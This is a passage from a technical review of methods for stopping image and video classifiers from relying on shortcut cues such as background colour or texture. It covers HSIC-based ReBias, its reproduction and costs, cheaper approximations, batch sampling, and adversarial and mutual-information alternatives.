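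Mucsányi and colleagues describe a partial result for non-linear networks. For very small Gaussian changes to a single image, two networks' outputs are independent exactly when their gradients with respect to the image are orthogonal. The result does not cover independence over a whole dataset. Two networks with orthogonal gradients can classify every natural image identically if their gradients differ only in directions along which natural images do not vary.

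The method worked in a small non-linear test. Bahng and colleagues trained a network on points with one bias coordinate and one signal coordinate, which were equally good predictors of the three classes in the training data. Ordinary training reached 55% accuracy on unbiased test data, while ReBias reached 89% when the biased networks received only the bias coordinate. The training data did not show which coordinate was the bias, so that information had to come from the design of the biased networks.

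### Results on Biased MNIST

Bahng and colleagues compared ReBias with three other methods. One of them, RUBi, was developed for visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image and can often guess the answer from the question alone. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) adds a branch that receives only the question. During training, the branch's output becomes a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the main model's scores. In the paper's example, a question about the colour of a banana, the mask favours "yellow", which lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 for a yellow banana and raises it from 0.69 to 1.20 for a green one. The model therefore learns more from examples that contradict the bias.

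Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, proposed LearnedMixin. It first trains a bias-only model and freezes it, then trains the main model as part of an ensemble whose prediction is

softmax(log p + t log b).

Here p and b are the class probabilities from the main and bias-only models, and t is a non-negative weight that the main model learns for each example. An extra penalty keeps t from going to zero, which would make the ensemble ignore the bias-only model. At test time, the main model predicts without the bias-only model. For Biased MNIST, the 1 × 1 network serves as the bias-only model in LearnedMixin and as the question-only branch in RUBi.

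The third method, HEX, computes texture statistics from the grey levels of neighbouring pixels and projects them out of the features, so it needs no biased network.

The table gives unbiased accuracy with standard errors over three runs, and biased accuracy in brackets.

| Method | ρ = 0.999 | ρ = 0.997 | ρ = 0.995 | ρ = 0.99 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 10.4% ± 0.5 (100%) | 33.4% ± 12.1 (100%) | 72.1% ± 1.9 (100%) | 89.1% ± 0.1 (100%) | 51.2% (100%) |
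| HEX | 10.8% ± 0.4 (71.3%) | 16.6% ± 0.8 (77.7%) | 19.7% ± 1.9 (80.8%) | 24.7% ± 1.6 (66.6%) | 18.0% (74.1%) |
| LearnedMixin | 12.1% ± 0.8 (2.9%) | 50.2% ± 4.5 (6.7%) | 78.2% ± 0.7 (17.5%) | 88.3% ± 0.7 (33.6%) | 57.2% (15.2%) |
| RUBi | 13.7% ± 0.7 (99.9%) | 43.0% ± 1.1 (99.4%) | 90.4% ± 0.4 (99.5%) | 93.6% ± 0.4 (100%) | 60.2% (99.7%) |
| ReBias | 22.7% ± 0.4 (100%) | 64.2% ± 0.8 (100%) | 76.0% ± 0.6 (100%) | 88.1% ± 0.6 (100%) | 62.7% (100%) |

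ReBias helped most under the strongest correlations. At ρ = 0.997 its accuracy was nearly double the plain network's and varied far less between runs. It also had the best score at ρ = 0.999, but that score was 22.7%, which implies that it classified only about 14% of the bias-conflicting images correctly. At ρ = 0.995 it was 3.9 percentage points above the plain network and 14.4 points below RUBi, and at ρ = 0.99 it was a point below the plain network. ReBias had the highest average, but RUBi would come first if the two highest correlation levels were left out.

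HEX did badly, which is unsurprising for a method that targets grey-level texture.

At ρ = 0.99, LearnedMixin had learned shape but tended to avoid the digit associated with an image's colour. It classified only a third of the biased test images correctly, yet its unbiased accuracy implies about 94% on bias-conflicting images, compared with 88% for the plain network. Clark and colleagues found a similar tendency in a simpler ensemble with t fixed at 1. On a three-class language task, in examples where another cue showed the bias to be unreliable, that model gave the class suggested by the bias an average probability of 22.5%, although ignoring the bias would have given 33%. Learning t solved the problem there, but on Biased MNIST the penalty that keeps t above zero may have brought it back.

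### The 2021 reproduction

Chakraborty and Das ran the released code unchanged on Biased MNIST and also tested four weaker correlations. The table gives their unbiased accuracies, again averaged over three runs.

| ρ | Plain network | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.2% | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.997 | 48.6% | 35.5% | 62.0% |
| 0.995 | 73.0% | 65.8% | 75.8% |
| 0.99 | 88.1% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
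| 0.98 | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| 0.95 | 96.9% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| 0.90 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 0.85 | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |

The replication describes its results as within 1% of the originals, but only some of them are. Its ReBias scores are 0.2 to 2.2 points lower than the published ones, close enough to confirm them. But the plain network scored 15 points higher than published at ρ = 0.997, which cuts the gain from ReBias there from 31 points to 13. RUBi scored 25 points lower than published at ρ = 0.995, below even the plain network, so its published lead over ReBias at that level is uncertain.

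In both sets of results, ReBias helped on this dataset only when ρ was at least 0.995. At ρ = 0.99 and below, the plain network did slightly better in every case.

Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce HEX or LearnedMixin. Bahng and colleagues had not released their HEX code. According to Chakraborty and Das, the released version of LearnedMixin doesn't form the ensemble that Clark and colleagues describe, and the released version of RUBi also differs from the original. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about either method as first published.

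The optimiser also affects the scores. In a separate comparison by Bahng and colleagues, replacing Adam with a variant called AdamP raised ReBias's score from 22.9% to 30.5% at ρ = 0.999 and from 63.0% to 70.9% at ρ = 0.997. They recommend AdamP for new work. A fair comparison between ReBias and a plain network requires the same optimiser for both.

### Texture in photographs

For photographs, Bahng and colleagues grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. The main network was a ResNet-18, whose final features can draw on a region 435 pixels wide. The biased network, BagNet-18, could use only patches 43 pixels wide, which can show fur or water but not the outline of most animals. They set the kernel bandwidth to the median distance between features, which the code recalculates every epoch.

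No texture labels existed, so the researchers sorted the test images into nine clusters by texture. The unbiased accuracy is the average accuracy over all combinations of cluster and class with more than ten images. They also tested on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that an earlier network had misclassified, often because of the background, and on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other distortions. Stylised ImageNet, another method in the table, adds copies of the training images with altered textures.

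| Method | Biased | Unbiased | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 90.8% ± 0.6 | 88.8% ± 0.6 | 24.9% ± 1.1 | 54.2% |
| BagNet-18 alone | 67.7% ± 0.3 | 65.9% ± 0.3 | 18.8% ± 1.1 | 31.7% |
| Stylised ImageNet | 88.4% ± 0.5 | 86.6% ± 0.6 | 24.6% ± 1.4 | 61.1% |
| LearnedMixin | 64.1% ± 4.0 | 62.7% ± 3.1 | 15.0% ± 1.6 | 27.5% |
| RUBi | 90.5% ± 0.3 | 88.6% | 27.7% ± 2.1 | 53.7% |
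| ReBias | 91.9% ± 1.7 | 90.5% ± 1.7 | 29.6% ± 1.6 | 57.5% |

The gain of 1.7 points in unbiased accuracy is no larger than its standard error. Biased accuracy rose too, by 1.1 points, so much of the gain may be a general improvement. The increase from 24.9% to 29.6% on ImageNet-A is better evidence because it is more than twice its standard error. But ImageNet-A contains many kinds of difficult image, so the result doesn't show that the network relied less on texture in particular.

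Chakraborty and Das could not repeat this experiment. Their graphics card had room for batches of only 16 images instead of 128, and the gradients exploded after the first epoch of ReBias. Adding up the gradients from eight batches before each update did not help, because each HSIC estimate still compared only 16 images. Bahng and colleagues confirmed to them that HSIC needs large batches. Something else was probably wrong too, because BagNet trained alone, with no HSIC term, scored 0% on the unbiased measure, and the plain ResNet-18 reached only 5.9% on ImageNet-A. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether ReBias works on photographs.

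### Scenery in videos

A network that classifies actions in videos can often recognise surfing from the water without analysing the movement. Bahng and colleagues trained on ten classes from Kinetics, a collection of ordinary videos, and tested on Mimetics, in which mime artists perform the same actions without the usual setting. The main network used 3D filters that span several frames, and the biased network used 2D filters that process each frame separately. The team computed HSIC on the class scores instead of the features because this made training more stable.

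ReBias raised accuracy on Mimetics from 18.9% ± 0.4 to 22.4% ± 1.3, and accuracy on Kinetics was 55.8% compared with 54.5%. The improvement on Mimetics is probably real, but 22.4% is still low when guessing would give 10%. RUBi and LearnedMixin fell to 13.4% and 11.4% on Mimetics and also lost more than half their accuracy on Kinetics. Bahng and colleagues suspect that changing the predictions during training kept these methods from learning such a difficult task. ReBias only adds a term to the loss and does not change the predictions.

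Bao, Yu and Kong (2021), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, added a second biased branch. The first uses 2D filters, as in ReBias. The second has the same 3D structure as the main branch but receives the frames' features in shuffled order, which scrambles the movement. The main branch's loss includes its HSIC with each biased branch. On ten classes, this raised accuracy on Mimetics from 26.6% to 34.4% and left accuracy on Kinetics at 91.2%. The Mimetics percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 128, so the test set may have had 128 videos, in which case the gain was only ten videos. In another test, updating all the branches together worked slightly better than alternating between them.

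Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, applied the same idea to transformers. Their main network is a video transformer, and the biased one is either an image transformer applied to each frame separately, or a copy of the main architecture that receives shuffled frames or one frame repeated. They set λ to 1,000. The HSIC values in their main test were between 0.0003 and 0.0007, so the penalty added between 0.3 and 0.7 to the loss. Some versions also trained the main features to make a scene classifier fail, using scene predictions from a pretrained network in place of labels.

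Reliance on scenery was measured by removing the people from the videos and dividing the accuracy on these empty scenes by the accuracy on the originals. On 32 actions that people find hard to recognise from shuffled frames, the plain transformer had a ratio of 77.0% and an accuracy of 80.9%. The version with the lowest ratio, 66.5%, had an accuracy of only 73.9%. On 13 other actions that depend on movement, a version without the scene classifier improved both measures, lowering the ratio from 79.4% to 67.3% and raising accuracy from 80.1% to 83.8%.

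Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that a smaller HSIC does not directly mean less bias. Among the six versions tested on the 32 actions, the one with the lowest HSIC had the second-highest ratio, and the one with the lowest ratio had the second-highest HSIC. A smaller HSIC means that the two networks' features are less dependent, but two networks with different architectures may differ for reasons unrelated to scenery.

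### When the biased network learns real signal

BagNet's 65.9% unbiased accuracy in the ImageNet experiment is far above the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. The texture clusters are only approximate, but a score this high suggests small patches contain evidence about the class, such as feathers or fur. Penalising dependence on BagNet therefore discourages some useful features along with the shortcuts. The second ReBias update can make this worse because it rewards the biased network for matching the main one. If the main network uses a useful feature that the biased network can represent, this update may lead the biased network to learn it too.

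In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) tried their earlier ensemble methods with a smaller general-purpose model in place of one designed around a known bias. The main model always performed poorly, sometimes close to chance, probably because the smaller model had learned much of the real task and the main model therefore avoided valid ways of solving it.

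Their alternative trains both models together. The loss is the cross-entropy of the ensemble plus 0.2 times the cross-entropy of the smaller model, which encourages the smaller model to learn the simple patterns and leave the complex ones to the larger model. They also require the two models to be independent given the label, because two models that both predict the label cannot be independent over all the data. Instead of using HSIC, they give each model a final classifier that predicts the label as well as possible from that model's features alone. If both models contain the same information, the ensemble counts it twice and predicts less accurately, so training tends to remove it from one of them. The smaller model still has to be weaker. When both had the same architecture, the results were often worse than with no debiasing.

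ReBias could use conditional independence in the same way, by averaging HSIC within classes. Training would then not penalise the main network merely because both networks predict the digit. But this would not correct a badly chosen biased network. If the task were to name the background colour and shape were the bias, a 1 × 1 network would capture the signal, and either version of ReBias would push the main network away from the right answer.

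The ruler beside a lesion is a harder case than a coloured background, because a network restricted to small patches could detect the lesion's texture, which helps with diagnosis, as well as the ruler's markings. Restricting the network's input may work better than restricting its filters. An engineer could cover the lesion and train the biased network on the surrounding skin, where most rulers and ink marks lie. If the cover also hides the lesion's size and shape, for example because it is the same large disc in every image, the network should come closer to the precision condition, though it would still miss any ruler under the disc.

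## What the penalty costs in time, memory and batch size

An HSIC penalty compares every image in a batch with every other, so doubling the batch size quadruples the number of comparisons. This rarely slows training, because the network itself does far more arithmetic. Batch size is a more serious limit, because a batch small enough to fit in a graphics card's memory may contain no images of a digit in a colour other than its usual one.

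### Counting the operations

For m images with d features each, the feature kernel matrix K takes about m²d multiplications, because each pair of images needs a distance between two vectors of length d. The colour matrix L takes only m² comparisons. The trace in the plug-in estimator looks more expensive, since multiplying m × m matrices in the ordinary way takes m³ multiplications. But the trace of a product of two symmetric matrices is just the sum of their entry-by-entry products, as Kalinke and Szabó (2023), in *Nyström M-Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, point out, and this takes only m² steps. Centring needs no matrix multiplication either. If rᵢ and sᵢ are the sums of row i in K and L, then

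tr(KHLH) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − (2/m) Σ rᵢsᵢ + (Σ rᵢ)(Σ sᵢ)/m².

The table works out the counts for 512 features, with 4 bytes for each matrix entry.

| Images compared | Feature kernel matrix (m²d) | Trace by row sums (m²) | Naive product or inversion (m³) | Memory per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 million | 66 thousand | 17 million | 0.26 MB |
| 4,096 | 8.6 billion | 17 million | 69 billion | 67 MB |
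| 60,000 | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 billion | 216 trillion | 14.4 GB |

A ResNet-18 uses about 1.8 billion multiplications in the forward pass for one photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, and roughly twice that in the backward pass. One training step on 256 photographs therefore uses about 1.4 trillion multiplications. The penalty, including its own backward pass, adds around 0.1 billion, or less than 0.01%.

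The conditional formula of Reimers and colleagues inverts an m × m matrix for a batch of m images, so its arithmetic grows with m³. For a batch of 4,096 images, that is still about 0.3% of the network's arithmetic, although graphics cards invert matrices less efficiently than they multiply them. Averaging HSIC within classes takes less computation than even the unconditional penalty. With ten equally common classes, it compares a tenth as many pairs.

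The penalty's extra computation matters more when the trained part of the network is small. For a batch of m images, a single layer with d inputs and d outputs, trained on fixed CLIP features, takes md² multiplications. The kernel matrix takes m²d, so the two are equal when the batch has as many images as there are features. In ReBias, the main source of extra computation is training the second network.

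A significance test also takes more computation than the training penalty, because it usually recomputes HSIC for many random shufflings of the labels, while the penalty needs only one evaluation per training step. *A Martingale Kernel Independence Test* (2026) reports that, on a graphics card, HSIC with 200 shuffles took about 0.03 seconds and a related statistic that needs no shuffling took about 0.001 seconds. In larger settings, HSIC with shuffling took 60 times as long as the other statistic.

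### Fitting the matrices in memory

The kernel matrices K and L for all 60,000 training images take 14.4 GB each, which would fill most graphics cards even without the copies that software keeps for the backward pass. The formula with row sums avoids storing the full matrices. The algorithm in *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* computes one column of K and one of L at a time, adds their products to a running total, records the two column sums and discards the columns. For 60,000 images, each column takes 0.24 MB. The number of operations stays the same and the result is exact.

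This works well for measuring a trained network, because measurement needs no gradient. In training, standard software would keep every column for the backward pass, which would eliminate the memory saving unless the code recomputed the columns.

Moderately large samples don't need such a device. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares network features using the full kernel matrix for 25,000 images, which takes 2.5 GB at 4 bytes per entry. It loads the matrix in blocks of rows but joins the blocks before applying the estimator.

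### Block averages

The simplest estimator that needs less computation splits the m images into blocks of b, computes the corrected HSIC in each block and averages the results. This reduces the number of pairs from m² to mb, which is a sixteenth as many for 4,096 images in blocks of 256. Different processors can also handle different blocks.

The block estimate still equals the true HSIC on average over random samples, but it ignores every pair of images from different blocks. If features and colour are independent, its standard deviation is √(m/b) times that of the full estimate, or four times in this example. If they are strongly dependent, the two estimates are about equally precise. Using blocks therefore reduces precision most when the dependence is close to zero, which is where a successful penalty should bring it.

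### Random Fourier features

A Gaussian kernel is an average of cosine waves over random frequencies, so averaging over a finite sample of frequencies approximates it. The method works as follows for features Z and ten background colours.

1. Draw D/2 random vectors ω from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ in each coordinate, where σ is the bandwidth.
2. For each image, compute cos(ωᵀz) and sin(ωᵀz) for every ω and multiply them by √(2/D). The dot product of two images' lists now approximates their Gaussian similarity.
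3. Represent each colour by ten indicators, which reproduce the exact-match kernel without any approximation.
4. Subtract the batch mean from every column, compute the D × 10 matrix of covariances and add up the squares of its entries.

The method takes about mdD operations and mD memory, so both grow linearly with the batch size m. It takes less work than the exact calculation only if D, the number of random features, is well below m. With 512 random features, it saves nothing on a batch of 256 but cuts the work to about an eighth on a batch of 4,096.

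The approximation can miss dependence at frequencies it did not sample. Ren, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Learning Significant Fourier Feature Pairs for Statistical Independence Testing*, give an example in which two variables depend on each other only through a wave of one frequency. With the median bandwidth, HSIC falls exponentially as that frequency rises, because the Gaussian kernel gives high frequencies little weight. Exact HSIC already has this weakness, and using a small random sample of frequencies makes it worse.

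Their remedy is to learn the scaling applied to the data before the random frequencies, so that the test is most likely to detect dependence. They tested it on up to 60,000 samples. On 128 images with 12,288 pixel values each and only ten random features, most linear-time tests detected dependence less often than the quadratic ones, but a version with a learned scale for every input dimension did well. In a debiasing penalty, learning the scale would mean training it to increase HSIC while training the network to lower it, much as in adversarial training.

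Li, Pogodin and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization*, used random features at scale, though for the opposite purpose. Their method, SSL-HSIC, trains a network without class labels by maximising the HSIC between an image's features and its identity, so that different crops and recolourings of one photograph get similar features. With two versions of each of 4,096 photographs, an exact kernel matrix would have 67 million entries. Random features made the computation grow only linearly with the batch size.

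The table shows how the number of random features affected accuracy on ImageNet. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs and then fitted a linear classifier to its features.

| Random features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 | 66.0% |
| 128 | 66.2% |
| 256 | 66.2% |
| 512 | 66.4% |
| 1,024 | 66.5% |
| 2,048 | 66.5% |
| Exact kernel | 66.7% |

Even with 64 features, the result was less than one percentage point worse, but only because the method drew new frequencies at every step; fixed sets performed poorly. A debiasing penalty should also redraw its frequencies, because the network could otherwise learn to keep depending on colour in ways that fixed frequencies do not detect. If the colour kernel is computed exactly, the plug-in estimate is linear in K, so the gradient averaged over new draws equals the gradient of the exact penalty.

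### Nyström approximation

The Nyström method compares each of the n images with a small random subset of n′ landmark images instead of with every other image. Kalinke and Szabó's four-step version starts from HSIC as the distance in kernel space between the average of the real pairs and the average under independence.

1. Choose n′ landmarks at random.
2. Compute the similarity of every image to every landmark, separately for features and colours. Multiply the two to get the similarity of the pairs.
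3. For the features, the colours and the pairs, find the weighted sum of landmarks that comes closest to the average over all n images. Each case requires solving a system of n′ equations.
4. Compute the distance from these three weighted sums.

The running time grows as n′³ + n′n, where n is the number of images and n′ is the number of landmarks. If n′ is about √n, both terms are about n^(3/2). For 60,000 images, that is about 245 landmarks and 15 million steps, compared with 3.6 billion steps for the full matrix. An earlier Nyström estimator took n′³ + n(n′)² steps, so it was faster than using the full matrix only with fewer than √n landmarks.

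Kalinke and Szabó prove that if the kernel's eigenvalues fall quickly, about √n landmarks, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough for the error in the square root of HSIC to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for the full plug-in estimator. If the eigenvalues fall slowly, the method needs more landmarks, and in the worst case the saving disappears. Kalinke (2025), in *Kernel-based information theoretical measures*, proves that no estimator can improve on the 1/√n rate for a broad class of kernels that includes the Gaussian. A faster method can therefore match the rate of the full calculation, but a better estimator cannot make a small batch as precise as a much larger one.

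In experiments on an ordinary computer with 32 processor cores, the new estimator was faster than both the earlier Nyström method and random Fourier features from about 500 samples upward. In small samples, it detected dependence slightly less often than they did. With four variables and 1,500 samples, it ran twice as fast as the full estimator and gave results of the same quality, using 8√n landmarks for n samples. At a batch size of 256, that rule would use half the batch as landmarks, so there would be little to gain.

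Landmarks also pose a particular problem for debiasing because they may include no bias-conflicting images. At ρ = 0.99, sixteen random landmarks from a batch of 256 contain only 0.16 such images on average. If the features separate the digits and the colour kernel is exact-match, a red eight resembles neither a red three nor a blue eight when features and colour are compared together, so the landmarks may not represent it at all.

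Some linear-time measures do not use kernels. *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test* (2025) describes a method that makes a single pass over the data to compute a chosen list of mixed moments, which are averages of products of functions of the two variables. The method detects only dependence that shows up in those moments, and the paper still recommends HSIC as a strong default for small and medium samples. For an ordinary training batch, computing HSIC exactly is usually best.

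### Small batches and the average of many estimates

Training on small batches is already a form of block averaging, since the total penalty over an epoch is the sum of the HSIC estimates from separate batches. The average over many batches approaches the true value with the corrected estimator, but stays too high with the plug-in estimator, because averaging does not remove an upward error that every batch shares.

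In the earlier example of an independent feature with ten equally common values, this error was about 0.026 for a batch of 32. Averaging over more batches of that size does not reduce it. The mean over the 1,875 batches that cover the 60,000 training images is still close to 0.026, whereas a single plug-in estimate from all 60,000 images would average about 0.00001.

Because normalised HSIC is a ratio, its terms also need to be averaged over the batches before the division. *Objectives Matter* (2023) does this with the corrected estimates of HSIC(Z, B), HSIC(Z, Z) and HSIC(B, B), using a second network's features as B. Its results did not differ noticeably between batch sizes of 32 and 1,024. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, the corrected score for shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054, so almost no upward error remained.

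The number of features affects computing time more than precision. Xiong and colleagues derive an upper bound on the variance of the corrected estimator that does not depend on the number of features, so a wider layer does not by itself require a larger batch.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether larger batches improve training. SSL-HSIC's accuracy rose from 63.7% with batches of 256 to 67.1% with 2,048, then fell to 66.7% with 4,096. In Greenfeld and Shalit's regression experiments on synthetic data, however, batches of 64 or 128 did considerably worse than batches of 32. They had expected the plug-in error to hurt small batches, and they did not explain the result. Larger batches mean fewer weight updates per epoch, which may be part of the reason. Neither set of experiments included a rare group of bias-conflicting images.

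### Batches without a counterexample

In Biased MNIST, colour and shape indicate different digits only in bias-conflicting images. The table gives the expected number of these images in a random batch of 256, and how often a batch or a class group contains none. A class group is all the images of one digit in a batch, about 26 on average.

| ρ | Bias-conflicting images per batch | Batches with none | Class groups with none | Class groups with two or more |
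|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.56 | 8% | 77% | 2.8% |
| 0.995 | 1.28 | 28% | 88% | 0.75% |
| 0.997 | 0.77 | 46% | 93% | 0.28% |
| 0.999 | 0.26 | 77% | 97% | 0.03% |

In a batch with no bias-conflicting images, colour and digit determine each other, so an unconditional penalty discourages features that identify the digit as strongly as features that identify the colour. At ρ = 0.999, 77% of training steps use such a batch.

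The conditional penalty avoids this harm but has no effect in these batches. If all the threes in a batch are red, their colour matrix is constant, so HSIC within the class is zero and has no gradient.

One bias-conflicting image in a class group is still not enough for the corrected estimator. Suppose that one three is blue and the rest are red. Let A be the sum of the feature similarities among the red threes, counting each pair in both directions, and let c be the sum of the blue three's similarities to them. With an exact-match kernel on colour, the bracket in the corrected formula becomes

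A + (A + 2c) − 2(A + c) = 0,

whatever the features are. The estimator needs at least two bias-conflicting images in the same class. At ρ = 0.99, 2.8% of class groups have them. At ρ = 0.999, fewer than one group per epoch does. The estimate is still correct on average, because the rare groups that do contribute can give large values, but the network receives the penalty in occasional bursts.

The plug-in estimator does respond to a single blue three. In a group of n images, it equals 2/n² times the squared distance, in kernel space, between the blue three and the average of the red ones. Its gradient pulls the blue three's features towards those of the others, whether they differ because of colour or handwriting, since one image isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

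In small batches, many class groups have fewer than the four images that the corrected estimator needs. With ten classes, about 60% of the groups are too small in a random batch of 32, and about 11% in a batch of 64.

### Getting enough bias-conflicting images

The most direct remedy is a larger batch. A batch must contain 2,000 images at ρ = 0.99, or 20,000 at ρ = 0.999, to average two bias-conflicting images per class. The kernel matrix for 20,000 images takes 1.6 GB, which is feasible, but the network's intermediate results, which must be stored for the backward pass, usually take too much memory.

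Adding up gradients from several small batches does not help, as Chakraborty and Das found with ReBias. An engineer can instead process the large batch in two passes:

1. Run the images through the network in small groups, keeping only their features.
2. Compute HSIC for the whole batch and its gradient with respect to each feature vector.
3. Run each group through the network again and backpropagate the stored gradients.

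This method requires one extra forward pass and gives the gradient of the large-batch penalty. Each group must produce the same features in both passes, so batch normalisation and random dropout can cause small discrepancies.

With bias labels, stratified sampling takes less computation. The engineer can fill each batch with a fixed number of images for each combination of digit and colour group, for example 20 bias-aligned and six bias-conflicting images per digit. This leaves the conditional criterion unchanged. If features and colour are independent among the threes, they remain independent when the batch contains more blue threes, because the sampling doesn't alter what a blue three looks like. Sampling all hundred digit-colour pairs equally often also removes the unconditional penalty's conflict with classification.

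However, oversampling doesn't add information. With 60 bias-conflicting images in every batch, each one appears about 23 times per epoch at ρ = 0.99 and 234 times at ρ = 0.999, where the network may memorise them. Fully balanced batches of 256 would need about 230 bias-conflicting images. At ρ = 0.999 the training set has only 60, so each would appear almost four times in the same batch.

Such copies also distort the estimate. The corrected formula leaves out each image's comparison with itself but still includes its comparison with a copy, which is also a perfect match. Sampling without replacement within each batch avoids this. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when a batch contained several versions of one photograph, and they derived a separate correction for their setting.

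If the cross-entropy uses the same stratified batches, the sampling alone makes the network less likely to rely on colour. Comparing the network with one trained on these batches with λ = 0 would show what HSIC adds.

Another option is to store the features and labels from recent batches and compare the current images with them, while gradients flow only through the current images. Seven stored batches of 256 would bring the total above 2,000 images, and at 512 features per image the stored features take less than 4 MB. The drawback is that the stored features come from older versions of the network. Li and colleagues cite MoCo, which uses such a memory to compare each image with more of the others, but MoCo is a self-supervised method, so the evidence comes from a different task.

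CIRCE depends less on how batches are sampled because it centres the colours before training. The only blue three in a batch then has a negative colour-kernel entry with every red three, about −0.011 at ρ = 0.99, so the penalty still pulls their features together. Batches with no bias-conflicting images remain almost uninformative with any of the measures.

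## Choosing between HSIC, an adversary and mutual information

HSIC is estimated from each batch alone, which is why small batches limit it so much. Two other methods train a second network alongside the classifier, and its weights retain what it learned from earlier batches. In adversarial debiasing, the second network is an adversary that predicts the background colour from the features, while the encoder learns features that make this prediction fail. In the mutual-information approach, the second network estimates how much information the features contain about the colour, and the encoder learns to lower the estimate.

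### Gradient reversal

The usual way to train an adversary comes from Ganin and Lempitsky, who proposed it in 2015 for adapting a classifier to a new kind of image. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, write the main network's loss as

cross-entropy for the label − λ × cross-entropy for the bias.

For Biased MNIST, one training step goes as follows.

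1. Pass a batch through the encoder to get the features.
2. Compute the digit loss from the classifier and the colour loss from the adversary.
3. Backpropagate both losses. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back.
4. Update all the weights. The adversary becomes better at predicting the colour, and the encoder moves the features in the direction that makes this harder.

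The mutual information between the features Z and the colour B is I(Z; B) = H(B) − H(B | Z), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero exactly when Z and B are independent. The lowest cross-entropy that any adversary can reach is H(B | Z). With ten equally common colours, H(B) is 2.30 (in natural logarithms), so features and colour are independent when even the best possible adversary has a cross-entropy of 2.30.

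A real adversary may be worse than the best possible one, so subtracting its cross-entropy from H(B) gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. That bound can be zero even when the features reveal the colour completely. De Moura Matos and colleagues use an auxiliary bias classifier to find filters to remove from a trained network. They argue that this classifier limits the usable bias information, but this holds only if the classifier is perfect, so they retrain it repeatedly as the filters change.

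An adversary involves the same choice between unconditional and conditional independence as HSIC. At ρ = 0.99, features that record only the digit share 2.22 of the possible 2.30 nats of information with the colour, so an ordinary adversary heavily penalises a perfect digit classifier. Giving the adversary the digit label fixes this, because the encoder then only has to remove information about the colour that the label doesn't already provide.

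### Adversaries that are too strong or too weak

When an adversary gives the true colour a probability q, the gradient of its loss with respect to that colour's score has size 1 − q. This falls from 0.5 at q = 0.5 to 0.001 at q = 0.999, so the encoder gets almost no gradient when the features reveal the colour most clearly. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason one cannot train such an adversary to its optimum before each encoder update.

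A weak adversary causes a different problem, because its gradients reflect only the traces of colour it has learned to detect. If the encoder swaps the features of red and blue images, the current adversary misclassifies all of them and its loss is very high, but a retrained adversary could predict the colour as easily as before. Training can repeat this cycle without removing any colour information.

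The engineer has to balance the two networks through λ, the learning rates and the number of adversary updates per encoder update. In *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022) varied the penalty weight on COMPAS, a table of criminal records in which the bias variable is ethnicity. The adversary's results had little relation to the weight, and its best models, though nearly as good as those of their own method, occurred at arbitrary settings. With their mutual-information penalty, the correlation between the weight and the measured fairness was 0.92.

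### Other losses for the adversary

Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) replaced the reversed cross-entropy with a confusion loss. For C colours, the loss is −(1/C) Σ log q_k, where q_k is the adversary's probability for colour k. It is lowest when all the probabilities are equal, so the encoder can't reduce it by making the adversary confidently wrong. Its gradient with respect to a colour's score is q_k − 1/C. With ten colours and a confident adversary, this is about 0.9 for the predicted colour, so the gradient no longer vanishes. Equal probabilities are a sensible target only when the bias values are equally common. If a ruler appears in 10% of the images, the target should be 10% for a ruler and 90% for no ruler.

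Kim and colleagues (2019) started from mutual information and used the conditional entropy H(B | Z) in their loss. Ragonesi and colleagues point out that, in practice, Kim's group estimates this entropy with a network that predicts the bias. They train the encoder to make that network predict poorly, so their method is also adversarial.

For a continuous bias variable such as age, the obvious adversary predicts a number and minimises its squared error. Reversing that loss doesn't work well. The encoder can raise the error without limit by shifting every prediction by the same amount, and the shifted predictions still follow age exactly. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, use the squared correlation between true and predicted values instead, which shifting cannot change and which always lies between 0 and 1. Each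 iteration has three updates:

1. Update the encoder and the classifier to lower the classification loss.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and update the adversary to raise the squared correlation.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and update the encoder to lower it.

They prove that if no function of the features has any covariance with the bias variable, the variable's expected value does not depend on the features, a property called mean independence. For age, this is weaker than full independence because the spread of ages could still vary with the features. For a colour coded as ten indicators, the two are equivalent because the expected value of each indicator is the probability of that colour. In both cases, the result assumes an adversary that can represent every function and finds the best one.

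The main test was to distinguish brain scans of 122 people with HIV from those of 223 people without it. The people with HIV were older, and HIV also speeds up brain ageing, so the adversary was trained only on the people without HIV. Balanced accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.2%, and the squared distance correlation between features and age fell from 0.21 to 0.05. An adversary that used squared error left the distance correlation at 0.22 and lowered accuracy to 64.8%.

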